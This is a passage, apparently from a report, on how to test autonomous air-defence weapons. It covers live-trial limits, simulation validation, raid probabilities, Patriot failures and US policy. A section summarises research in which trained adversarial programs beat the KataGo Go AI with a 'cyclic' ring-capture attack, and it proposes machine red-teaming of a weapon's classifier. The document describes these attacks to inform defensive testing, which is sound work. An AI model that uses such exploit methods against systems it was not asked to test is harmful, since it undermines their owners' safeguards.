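Danger limits trials of close-range defences more than other trials. Thomas and Dickinson report that safety rules let crewed US Navy ships test these defences against only one of the Navy's six categories of anti-ship cruise missile, and only with restrictions. For most of the other categories, the Navy uses an old, remotely controlled destroyer with nobody aboard. Those trials show whether the radar, software and interceptors work against a close target, but not how sailors act when a missile is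 seconds away.

Testers can remove much of the danger by disabling launches and logging whether the battery would have fired, as suggested earlier for peacetime traffic. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report, describes a similar trial in March 2025. The US Navy and the Missile Defense Agency, which develops most US defences against ballistic missiles, tracked a real manoeuvring hypersonic target and simulated the shot. Such a trial tests the decision to launch but only simulates the missile's flight.

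Mass raids are hard to reproduce in peacetime because of their scale. In October 2023, the US Navy engaged two ballistic missile targets and two cruise missile drones at the same time, using six interceptors. In the 2024 edition of the same chapter, DOT&E called this the largest combined air and missile defence test yet in the Indo-Pacific region. Adding simulated attackers puts a realistic load on the battery's computers, but not on its radar.

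Radio regulations limit heavy jamming, because a jammer strong enough to blind a military receiver can also disrupt airliners and telephones. Engineers can jam a receiver inside a shielded chamber, and a range can sometimes use a single jammer. In June 2025, for example, the US Army destroyed a manoeuvring target that carried jamming equipment. The combined effect of many transmitters remains largely unmeasured. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more transmitters, of more types, to reproduce the crowded signals of a modern battlefield. The aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford has already deployed, but DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* reports that nobody has evaluated the ship's survivability amid jamming or crowded signals.

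Secrecy limits what testers can reveal about their own weapon and what they know about the enemy's. In a shielded chamber or a simulator, they can use secret radar settings without foreign receivers picking up the signals. To represent enemy weapons, they need models that intelligence agencies have checked. DOT&E reports that recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes had only two such models available for operational testing.

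A weapon must also avoid hitting civilians, whose wartime behaviour is hard to reproduce in trials. Airliners may divert, lose radio contact or switch off their transponders, and logs of peacetime traffic don't show how often this happens in war. Trials cannot recreate the defenders' fear either. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's radar system had tracked the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

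### Validation by parts

When engineers cannot test the whole, they can test its parts and build an argument from the results. DoD's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) describes a "building block" approach that runs from components through complete systems to several systems working together. For a simulation of the interceptor battery, the argument would have three steps:

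1. Compare the model of each part with measurements, such as radar data from a range and seeker data from a laboratory.
2. Check the links between parts, including the timing of messages and what happens when the computers are busy.
3. Run the assembled simulation, compare it with whatever live trials of the whole battery exist, and argue that it remains valid in larger raids.

The third step is the weakest. Testers of the US missile defence system had to deal with this weakness because they could not exercise the full system under wartime conditions. Dent and Parsons explain in *System-Level Accreditation Challenges for the Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* that interactions between elements can produce behaviour that testers do not see when they check each element alone. A small error can also grow during an engagement. In the interceptor battery, a slight radar error might delay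 a launch by a second, and the seeker might then start searching in the wrong part of the sky.

Trials of the whole Ford have produced such surprises. In 2021 the Navy set off explosions in the water near the ship, and this shock trial revealed several design shortfalls that simulation and component tests had missed, according to Shephard Media's *Ford-class carriers still struggle to hit design targets, says DOT&E*. In January 2025, a trial with simulated battle damage revealed that some of the ship's vital systems depended on one another in ways nobody had detected.

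Dent and Parsons propose accrediting simulations for narrow uses, such as assessing a defence against long-range missiles from one particular country. If the evidence does not support a stated use, the testers narrow it further or postpone it to a later test. This avoids overclaiming, but it may leave out the raid the ministry is worried about. Dent and Parsons think the hardest problem is gaining confidence in a simulation of conditions for which there is no operational data to compare it with.

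### A four-missile raid

Suppose single-missile trials have established that the interceptor battery stops an attacking missile with probability 0.95. If failures are independent, it stops all four missiles in a raid with probability 0.95⁴, or 0.81. If failures always coincide, so that the battery stops either every missile or none, the probability is 0.95. The gap grows with the size of the raid:

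| Missiles in the raid | All stopped, independent failures | All stopped, coinciding failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 81% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% |

Single-missile trials cannot show which column is right, because both give the same result for one missile. Which one is right depends on what causes the failures. Fuse faults in individual interceptors would probably occur independently, while a badly aligned radar could make the battery miss the whole raid.

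Stopping every missile is also only one measure of success. All four missiles get through in about six raids in a million if failures are independent, and in one raid in twenty if they coincide. An air base that can absorb one hit but not four would be much better off with independent failures, even though it would be less likely to escape untouched.

The true probability of stopping all four may fall below the range of 0.81 to 0.95, because the battery may perform worse against each missile in a raid than against one fired alone. Its radar has more to track, and debris from the first intercept can hide the next missile. If the chance of stopping each missile falls to 0.85 and failures are independent, the battery stops all four only 52% of the time.

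Live raids can provide the missing evidence. If each missile is intercepted independently with the original probability of 0.95, there is an 81% chance that at least one missile will get through in eight four-missile raids. The defense would almost certainly stop other missiles in the same raid, which would rule out the possibility that failures always occur together. Measuring a weaker tendency for failures to coincide would take many more raids.

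The same problem affects claims about mistaken launches. Suppose the battery fires at a friendly aircraft only if it misreads the identification signal and its classifier also misjudges the flight path. In separate tests, each safeguard fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, they occur together once in 10,000 encounters. If low flight behind hills causes both, the rate could be as high as one in 100, and the separate tests would give the same results.

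### The US Navy's raid test bed

The Navy measures ship self-defence by the probability of raid annihilation, the chance of defeating every missile in a raid. A ship may use any combination of interceptors, guns, decoys and a reduced radar signature. No single live test combines interceptors, decoys and signature reduction (McGinnity, 2015), so the Navy uses the Probability of Raid Annihilation test bed, the ship-defence simulation described earlier.

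The test bed links separate models of the ship's radars, missiles, decoys and command system, many of which run the actual shipboard software. If a simulated decoy draws a missile off course, the radar models receive the new path and the command system may change its planned launches. Failures can therefore coincide in the simulation, but only through causes the modellers included.

The Navy gathers its evidence in three phases, according to DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise*. It first launches surrogate missiles at the uncrewed test ship, which carries the combat system under test. It then repeats the exercise with a crewed ship of the class, within the safety limits. Finally, it runs the test bed against models of real enemy missiles. DOT&E noted in a later assessment of a destroyer that the aerial targets available as surrogates in live tests "do not fully emulate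 the most stressing threats".

The Navy planned to test the amphibious ship USS America live once in each of four scenarios and to simulate each scenario about 30 times. Earlier studies had validated many of the component models separately, but nobody had validated the whole test bed end to end when Thomas and Dickinson wrote in 2015. If a ship stops each missile with probability 0.95, it defeats a typical two-missile raid 90% of the time when failures are independent and 95% of the time when they coincide. One live success per scenario gives almost no evidence about which is true.

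Live firings by April 2016 indicated that the America had some defence against older anti-ship missiles. Its performance against newer ones would not be known until the test-bed work was complete, according to DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense (LHA(6))*. The Navy finished the test-bed runs in January 2018, but DOT&E put the detailed results in a classified report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well the simulation matched the four scenarios or what it predicted for newer missiles.

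Test beds for other ships took much longer. DOT&E's *DDG 1000* chapter for fiscal 2013 mentions the start of work on a version for the Zumwalt-class destroyer. The Navy began the test-bed runs in fiscal 2023 and finished them in fiscal 2025, according to later editions, titled *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer*. Meanwhile, DOT&E reported that live firings against the Zumwalt and the test ship had revealed limitations that might restrict the destroyer's air defence.

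The Ford's test bed still lacks essential live data. In early 2025, unplanned maintenance prevented a series of missile firings that the Navy needed to validate the test bed, and DOT&E reported at the end of the fiscal year that the Navy had not rescheduled them. Both types of littoral combat ship, a small Navy warship for coastal waters, had deployed by 2022 without any operational test of their defence against anti-ship missiles.

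The live data also depend on one uncrewed test ship, which is nearly 50 years old and has not been in dry dock for maintenance since 2012. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) describes holes in several of the ship's tanks and finds that the Navy has no clear plan to replace it. Navy acquisition officials told GAO that they had no requirement for such a ship after fiscal 2029. Operational testers disagreed, partly because simulations would still need live firings for validation.

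GAO also describes a simulation whose fidelity, according to test officials, had cut the number of live tests by at least half. The Navy had funded it steadily for decades and collected extensive data for it. This is a good reason to invest in simulation early, but a new weapon will not have decades of data behind it.

### Homeland missile defence

The US has run few live tests of its defence against long-range missiles for the number of scenarios it must cover. The system had 44 interceptors in 2021, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. Each carries a small vehicle that must find the incoming warhead in space and collide with it. The Missile Defense Agency has attempted about twenty intercepts since 1999 and succeeded in slightly more than half. It first intercepted a target in the class of an intercontinental missile in 2017, in a test that its director called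 realistic in Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*.

Even twenty successes in a row would leave an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, and that bound would apply only to conditions like those tested. The agency needs to know how the system performs under many combinations of missile type, decoys, raid size and available sensors. DOT&E accepts only that the system has demonstrated that it can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

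The simulations meant to fill the gap are incomplete. In 2024, over 90% of the models of weapon systems and sensors in the agency's ground tests were accredited, but DOT&E still judged the simulations "not adequate to conduct operational assessments". The unaccredited models included newer enemy missiles and the debris left by an intercept. The debris model matters mainly in a raid of several missiles, when later interceptors may have to find their targets among the fragments. Validating that model requires flight tests against targets with realistic payloads.

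The agency was developing a detailed digital simulation of the entire defence system, but withdrew the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it the following year. DOT&E considers a full assessment impossible without such a simulation. In December 2024, it also rejected the agency's test plan because it lacked resources for future flight tests. Funding for new ships to record those tests has since resolved one of DOT&E's main objections.

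### Patriot in 1991 and 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system resembles the interceptor battery and has a long combat record. In trials in the 1980s, it intercepted a Lance ballistic missile and another Patriot acting as a target. In the 1991 Gulf War, it faced Iraqi Scuds that had been modified to fly farther and often broke up as they descended. The pieces swerved unpredictably and could look like additional targets.

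The Army first claimed that the Patriot missile's success rates in the 1991 Gulf War were about 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, then lowered them to 70% and 40%. In 1992 GAO found that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest evidence that a warhead was destroyed. The true success rate could have been higher, but the Army lacked the data to show it.

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to engage a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. GAO traced the failure to a small rounding error in the software's timekeeping, which grew as the system ran. After about 100 hours, the error had shifted the radar's search area for the missile by nearly 700 metres. The Army had expected to run a Patriot for only a few hours in one place. Testers could have found this fault without an enemy or a missile by leaving a battery switched on for four days.

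In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot did much better against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements, eight of them confirmed successes and one a probable success. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after classifying each aircraft as an enemy missile. The board noted that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in training exercises, so these deaths resulted from a condition that could be reproduced in peacetime.

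Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were deployed, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. If each live trial had carried that risk, the chance of seeing no shootdown in 64 trials would have been 99.7%. The comparison is rough because some aircraft never flew near a Patriot and others passed several. Still, it shows how a fault too rare to appear in trials can kill people within weeks in a war, where there are many more encounters.

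### Recent wars as validation data

Recent wars have produced many more engagements. In April 2024, two US destroyers used their Aegis systems to intercept ballistic missiles in combat for the first time. US forces helped defend Israel again during its 12-day war with Iran in 2025. Iran also fired a salvo at an air base in Qatar during that war, and DOT&E credits Patriot with "some capability" against the raid. The Missile Defense Agency has analysed such engagements to assess performance, improve software and decide what to add to its test programme.

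As director of the agency, Collins told senators that layered defences can raise the probability of an intercept, and cited 17 months of attacks on Israel. The size of the benefit again depends on how often the layers fail against the same missiles. Two layers that each stop 80% of missiles stop 96% together if their failures are independent, but only 80% if both miss the same missiles. Combat records that track individual missiles through both layers could help show which case is closer to reality.

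Combat data are not a random sample, even if they are the top-ranked kind of referent. Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles at a city and the defenders ignore 30 that are heading for open ground. The battery never detects 10 of the other 70, fires at the remaining 60 and stops 54. The success rate in its logs is 90%, but it stopped only 77% of the dangerous missiles. The enemy also chose how to attack, and may change its methods before the next raid.

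Combat is much harder to measure than a trial. On a range, engineers know the target's path and can put instruments on the target. In war, they have the defenders' sensor records, some video and some wreckage. Even a missile that broke up may not have been hit. In 1991, US commanders decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

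Even good records may not reach independent testers. Patriots have helped defend Ukraine against Russian attacks, but DOT&E has no access to the US Army's data on how they performed.

Wars can also take equipment and troops away from testing. In fiscal 2024, the Missile Defense Agency cancelled a flight test of THAAD, an Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles late in their flight, because real-world events made equipment and a unit unavailable. The last flight test with a THAAD interceptor was in fiscal 2019, and DOT&E expected the next in fiscal 2027. The agency has meanwhile changed the system's software in response to combat, so performance in earlier engagements may not represent that of the current version.

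The most useful combat records for estimating mistaken launches would cover every friendly aircraft a battery tracked, including those it did not fire on. Without these records, analysts know how many friendly aircraft the battery shot down but not how many it could have shot down by mistake. They also cannot see how often a friendly aircraft's hostility score came close to the launch threshold. Units have an obvious reason to save data from a shootdown, but they may keep none from a night when hundreds of friendly aircraft passed safely.

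## Why the adversary is the hardest thing to simulate

Even complete combat records would describe only the raids an enemy has already flown. An enemy who sees what the battery handles badly has good reason to repeat it, so the next raid may differ from earlier ones. Engineers cannot measure that choice before the enemy makes it. Weather, hills and radar noise do not respond to the weapon, so with enough measurements engineers can learn how often a natural disturbance reaches an extreme value. When no range can stage a physical condition, they can still test at least parts of it.

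### Equipment and behaviour

Enemy equipment has to obey physics, which makes it easier to model than enemy behaviour. From photographs, intercepted signals or wreckage, analysts can estimate a drone's engine power, its top speed and how strongly it reflects radar. The estimates may be wrong, but testers can find out whether the errors matter. If the drone's top speed is between 180 and 220 kilometres per hour, they can simulate the raid at both speeds and compare the results.

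Behaviour covers everything the enemy decides, such as the route, the timing, the number of decoys and when to start jamming. Testers cannot learn by measuring a drone which valley the enemy will send it down. But equipment limits the enemy's options. A drone with a short range, for example, can approach only from certain directions, so a good equipment model helps testers list the possible tactics. Some features are partly equipment and partly behaviour, such as a jammer whose antenna is hardware but whose signals may come from software that the enemy can rewrite between raids.

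### What a validated threat model certifies

The threat model is the part of a simulation that represents enemy equipment and behaviour. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on its accuracy. Under DOT&E's simulation guidance, which refers to the 2009 version of the accreditation instruction, DOT&E also approves the validation report through its Threat Resource Activity, and the operational test agency then accredits the model for operational testing.

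The Department of Defense defines a referent broadly enough that, for a foreign missile, it could be an intelligence assessment that includes few measured flights or none. Validation then shows that the simulated missile matches what the intelligence agency knows about the real one closely enough for the intended use, but it can't check the simulation against anything the agency doesn't know.

Validation also does not show that the enemy will use the missile as the simulation does. Validators can check that a scripted raid follows the enemy's doctrine and past exercises, but such a script describes how the enemy planned to fight before it faced this battery.

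An accredited simulation can even leave out countermeasures. To illustrate a limitation that an accreditation should acknowledge, DOT&E's guidance describes an invented "Big Weapon Model" that includes no threat countermeasures and so runs every scenario "in a clear environment". Such a disclosure is useful only if it stays attached to the results, because three thousand runs without a mistaken launch are much less reassuring if no simulated enemy tried to cause one.

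### How the enemy's choice changes the failure rate

Let q(t) be the share of engagements in which the enemy uses tactic t, and f(t) the battery's failure rate against that tactic. The overall failure rate is:

p = Σ q(t) × f(t)

Testers can estimate f(t) by running tactic t many times, but they have no similar way to estimate q(t). If t were a type of weather, testers could estimate q(t) from decades of climate records. For a tactic, q(t) depends on what the enemy decides, and an enemy who learns which tactics have a high f(t) will use them more.

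Suppose an enemy drone follows close behind a friendly jet returning to base. The radar merges the two tracks, and the battery launches at the jet in 80% of such engagements. The scenario writers thought this tactic unlikely and put it in 1% of the simulated engagements. If the battery never fails otherwise, the testers report an average failure rate of 0.01 × 80%, or 0.8%. Once the enemy notices that the tactic works and always uses it, the failure rate is 80%.

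The battery has not changed, and the simulation may have reproduced every engagement correctly. More runs would not have helped. A million runs would give the average to within about 0.02 percentage points, but only for a mix of tactics the enemy has abandoned.

Analysts could have spotted the danger by sorting the runs by tactic. In 3,000 runs, about 30 would include the drone behind the jet, and about 24 of those would end in a mistaken launch. Live trials are much less likely to expose the danger, since 64 trials drawn from the same mix would have a 60% chance of producing no mistaken launches. If the scenario writers had never thought of the tactic, no runs would have included it, and the simulation would have produced no mistaken launches either.

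After engineers fix the battery's response to the worst tactic, an enemy can switch to the next worst, so the battery still performs worse than its average. Suppose a second tactic appears in 1% of the runs, as the first does, and causes a mistaken launch 30% of the time, while every other tactic causes one 0.1% of the time. Engineers correct the merged tracks, which lowers the first tactic's rate to 0.1% as well. The average rate falls from 1.2% to 0.4%, but the rate against an enemy who has worked out the next best option falls from 80% to 30%.

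### Average-case and worst-case claims

An average-case claim is that p is below some limit for a particular mix of tactics. A worst-case claim is that f(t) is below the limit for every tactic t in a named set. An average can't exceed its largest component, so if the worst-case claim is true, p is below the limit for any mix the enemy chooses from that set. p can still exceed the limit if the enemy uses a tactic from outside the set.

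Worst-case claims can be too pessimistic. The enemy may never discover the weakness or may have too few drones to exploit it. An enemy commander probably cares more about hitting the base than about tricking the battery into shooting down a friendly jet, and the best tactics for each may differ. The wartime rate would then fall between the average and the worst case, depending on how fast the enemy learns. Testers cannot measure that well in advance, so they should report both figures.

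Evidence can partly show how far apart the two can be, and the best of it comes from games, where researchers can play an adaptive opponent against the same program thousands of times.

### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing tens of millions of games against itself and plays far better than any human. Anyone who rated it on its games against professionals would have called it almost unbeatable.

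In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could feed any position into that network and read the output, but could not see its internal settings. Training the program took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

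The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running at 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches ahead. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, while the attacker plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, a search that can take over an hour.

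This "cyclic" attack was the second one the researchers found. Their first attacker beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers added a rule that forbade early passes, and that attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it learned the cyclic attack. The rule also created a new weakness, because in some positions a player should pass. Another attacker learned to set up those positions and win, although it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

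The same gap between ordinary strength and resistance to a dedicated opponent appears in a digital card game. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents that were closely matched when they played each other were 28 points apart against a program trained to exploit them. The result is tentative because the experiment had only one such training run per defence.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

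From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against an updated version that used only 32 visits. After further training against the improved program, the attacker won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to see whether the network's design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

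| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on example positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Training on example positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on example positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
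| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the defender reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against, and Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against a fixed attack took few resources. But the protection did not extend to small variations on those attacks. Human players find the various rings similar and about equally easy to defend against, while the program had to learn each one almost from scratch.

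The two attackers that faced the nine-round defender at higher visits show how misleading a failed attack can be. One won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and a tester who had trained only that attacker might have declared the defence a success. The other won 42% even though the defender searched sixteen times as much. Three defenders from earlier rounds had also seemed unusually robust, but the ninth-round attacker beat them too, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

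### How far the comparison with Go holds

A real enemy gets far fewer tries than the Go attacker, which played about a million games. Suppose the enemy has 100 plausible tactics, and only one of them works, with an 80% chance of success each time. If it tries a different tactic in each raid and starts again when it reaches the end of the list, it will need about 75 raids on average to get its first success. It also loses drones in each failed raid, and in the confusion of combat it may not be able to tell why a raid succeeded.

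The enemy also has less access. It cannot normally send the battery's classifier a million radar tracks and read the scores. It would have to capture a battery, steal the software or build an imitation, and attacks developed on an imitation may work poorly on the original. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won only 6.1% of its games against a second Go program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Win rates in Go don't carry over to weapons, but a tactic that caused mistaken launches in 3.5% of engagements would produce 350 times as many as a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows.

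People can also transfer an attack by understanding it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used the same trick, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. An enemy who learned of a weakness from an intercepted message, a defector or an ally's war could use it in the first raid.

Two other differences from Go probably favour the attacker. A Go player can only place a stone or pass, whereas an enemy can vary routes, timing, signals and decoys, and can invent new equipment. KataGo was also extremely strong on average, an advantage a weapon may lack. Another difference favours the defender, because engineers can update a battery during a war, whereas the Go researchers trained their attack against a fixed program. But each software change weakens the earlier evidence about the battery's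 failure rate, just when the enemy is changing tactics.

### Red teams and learned opponents

A red team is a group of people who play the enemy and try to win by any method the rules allow. The human operators on the enemy side of the F-35 simulator could do this if testers let them leave the script. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends adversarial testing, among other methods. It also warns that if a system contains software that testers cannot inspect to see how it works, the system's performance in untested scenarios is unknown.

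People searching without a machine's help may miss a serious weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of its weaknesses before their attackers did. Once the cyclic attack was public, other players used it to beat several top programs. This suggests testers should let a machine search for attacks and ask people to interpret and vary what it finds.

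For the interceptor battery, a machine search could work as follows:

1. Freeze the battery's software and connect it to the accredited simulation.
2. Let a learning program control the enemy drones and jammers, within the limits of the validated equipment models.
3. Reward the program whenever the battery launches at a friendly aircraft.
4. Repeat the most successful attacks on real hardware, to weed out those that exploit a fault in the simulator.
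5. Correct the battery's software, then train new opponents against the corrected version from several starting points.

This resembles the adaptive stress testing of aircraft collision warnings, except that it gives no extra reward for more likely disturbances, because an enemy has no reason to prefer a tactic that testers consider typical.

The fifth step is easy to skip because the old opponents will probably lose to the corrected software. A programme short of time could present that as proof, but the Go defenders also beat their old opponents. The computing power needed is an obstacle too. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Searches that need less would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which looks for situations that a program handles badly and doesn't train an opponent to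 find them.

If a learned opponent wins 80% of the time, the worst case in the simulation is at least that bad. We can conclude much less from an opponent that keeps losing, as the 4% result in Go showed. A test report should therefore state how many opponents the team trained, how different their starting points were and how much computing power each received. Finding no attack after a weekend of training is weak evidence that none exists, and a month of training is only slightly better if every opponent began from the same place.

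Tseng and colleagues suggest other ways to make the program more robust, such as training it against a varied population of opponents or letting it adapt while someone is trying to exploit it. They did not test either idea. The second would be awkward for a weapon, because a battery that adapted during a war would no longer behave as it did when testers evaluated it.

### Libraries and claims about named tactics

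Testers can build a library of known tactics from intelligence reports, exercises, recent wars, red teams and learned opponents, then run each tactic against every new software version. The library is good for catching old weaknesses that return, but it is a poor test of how the battery copes with new tactics, especially if the developers have trained the software on it. Testers should keep some tactics secret from the developers, as they do with independent test data for the classifier.

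A library also allows a claim that the enemy's choices within it cannot undermine, such as "the battery's failure rate is at most 5% against each of these tactics". The evidence has to cover each tactic separately. If testers divide 64 live trials equally and see no failures, they get these upper bounds:

| Tactics in the named set | Live trials of each | Upper bound for the worst tactic |
|---|---|---|
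| 1 | 64 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 17% |
| 8 | 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 4 | 53% |
| 64 | 1 | 95% |

The 95% confidence applies to the whole set, because if the battery failed more often than the bound against any one tactic, it would have less than a 5% chance of recording no failures against that tactic alone.

Simulation can supply far more runs per tactic than live trials. Simulating 20 tactics 3,000 times each takes 60,000 runs, and if none fails, the simulated failure rate is at most 0.1% against every tactic in the set. But each tactic has its own validation error, and a simulator that is accurate for straight approaches may be badly wrong about a drone hidden behind a jet.

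Each entry should describe a range of variations, and testers should search that range for the worst one. "A drone follows a friendly jet" could mean a distance of 50 metres or 500, directly behind or slightly below, and the Go defenders lost to variations that human players consider trivial. The bound for the worst tactic is valid only if the search finds the worst variation. Running random variations instead would bring back the problem of averages.

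A conditional claim should also lapse when its condition fails. If intelligence or combat reveals a tactic outside the set, the ministry no longer has a bound for the enemy it faces and needs to test the new tactic quickly. A claim that can lapse is less convenient than a single failure rate, but a commander can respond when it does, for example by requiring a person to approve every launch until the new results arrive.

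### What US policy demands

The US Department of Defense's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, required testing and training to "ensure" that these weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. The current version, from January 2023, calls for "sufficient confidence" that they will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that this is a softer requirement than "ensure". However, the 2023 directive's separate section on testing still uses "ensure".

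The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy actions among the possible causes of a "failure". The ministry in our example would therefore have to count a mistaken launch even if an enemy had provoked it. The directive requires it to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission, but gives no number. Its glossary does not define an adaptive adversary.

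A scripted raid could satisfy the phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures", but it can hardly test adaptation, because nothing the battery does changes the script. A red team or a learned opponent that can study the results and try again comes much closer to testing it. The results still support confidence only about opponents with similar skill, equipment and time. Nobody can test every tactic an enemy might invent, so the requirement can be met only if officials read "sufficient confidence" as confidence about a stated set of countermeasures.

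Other parts of the directive deal with enemies who change after the weapon enters service. Tests of AI-enabled weapons must confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly with new data, and the military services must arrange monitoring to identify when changed conditions call for more testing. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs a new review if the expected countermeasures change substantially, but this rule does not apply to the interceptor battery, which is exempt from senior review.

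The 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The update ordered by the June 2026 presidential memorandum was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and CSIS reports that the memorandum also requires annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published its case for revising the definitions. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) had written to the defense secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if a revision shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he warned in the letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians.

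Congress may put the requirement into law. A Senate committee approved a text that would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that covered weapons work against adaptive adversaries, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could give testers early warning that an enemy had found a weakness. Searching for new attacks after every software change takes more people and computing power than watching a scripted raid, and DOT&E could have to do it with less money, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

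### Live trials have stand-in enemies too

Live trials have the same problem. The "enemy" on a test range is a surrogate drone flown by a contractor or a friendly unit on a route the testers approved, and its tactics are as much a guess as those in the simulation.

To see how much of the problem the two methods share, let q_R(t) and f_R(t) be the real enemy's mix of tactics and the battery's real failure rates, and let q_E(t) and f_E(t) be those in the evaluation, whether live or simulated. Then:

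real rate − evaluated rate = Σ q_R(t) × [f_R(t) − f_E(t)] + Σ [q_R(t) − q_E(t)] × f_E(t)

The first sum comes from errors in estimating how the battery performs against each tactic. Live trials reduce it because they use the real radar and software, though a surrogate drone can still differ from the enemy's. The second sum comes from guessing the wrong mix of tactics, and live trials don't reduce it. If both evaluations give the drone-behind-the-jet tactic a 1% share and the enemy always uses it, the second sum is 79.2 percentage points in each.

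The reply is correct about the mix of tactics, so ministries should also name the set of tactics that each claim from live trials covers. Simulated runs are still not equivalent to live ones, because the simulation adds its own errors in how it represents each tactic.

Range safety rules would also forbid a live trial in which a drone flies close behind a crewed jet. Simulation can try the tactic safely, along with thousands of others, but its model of how the radar merges two tracks may be wrong. Testers could find the tactic in simulation, then check it live by flying a drone behind an uncrewed target that transmits a friendly identification signal, with the battery's launchers disabled. If the battery really chooses to fire 80% of the time, three such trials would have a 99% chance of showing it at least once.

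## The margin-and-uncertainty method used for nuclear weapons

US nuclear weapon designers have had no complete live trials since 1992, when the country stopped explosive testing, whereas testers of an autonomous weapon can check a few simulated results on a range. The designers judge warheads from simulations, component tests and records of past explosions, and organise the evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). For each stage of a warhead's operation, they compare the safety margin with the uncertainty about that margin. A warhead can pass without anyone having measured its failure rate, which makes the method attractive for weapons whose failures are too rare to count.

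### Certification without explosive tests

Before 1992, nuclear tests made up for weak simulations. Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, recall that designers used correction factors to make incomplete physics models match test results. The models worked best for designs that lay between tested ones. Goodwin was a senior manager at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Juzaitis at Los Alamos. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* reports that confidence in the weapons also relied heavily on designers who had taken part in successful tests.

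The Department of Energy set up a programme in 1993 to preserve this expertise without nuclear explosions. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*, a 2008 study that Congress requested, describes one of its main tools, the hydrotest. Scientists use high explosive to crush a core of harmless metal, X-ray the implosion and compare the images with a simulation. They also run underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, and they still draw on the 928 nuclear explosions in Nevada, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Certification ends when the laboratory directors formally declare that the weapons meet their military requirements.

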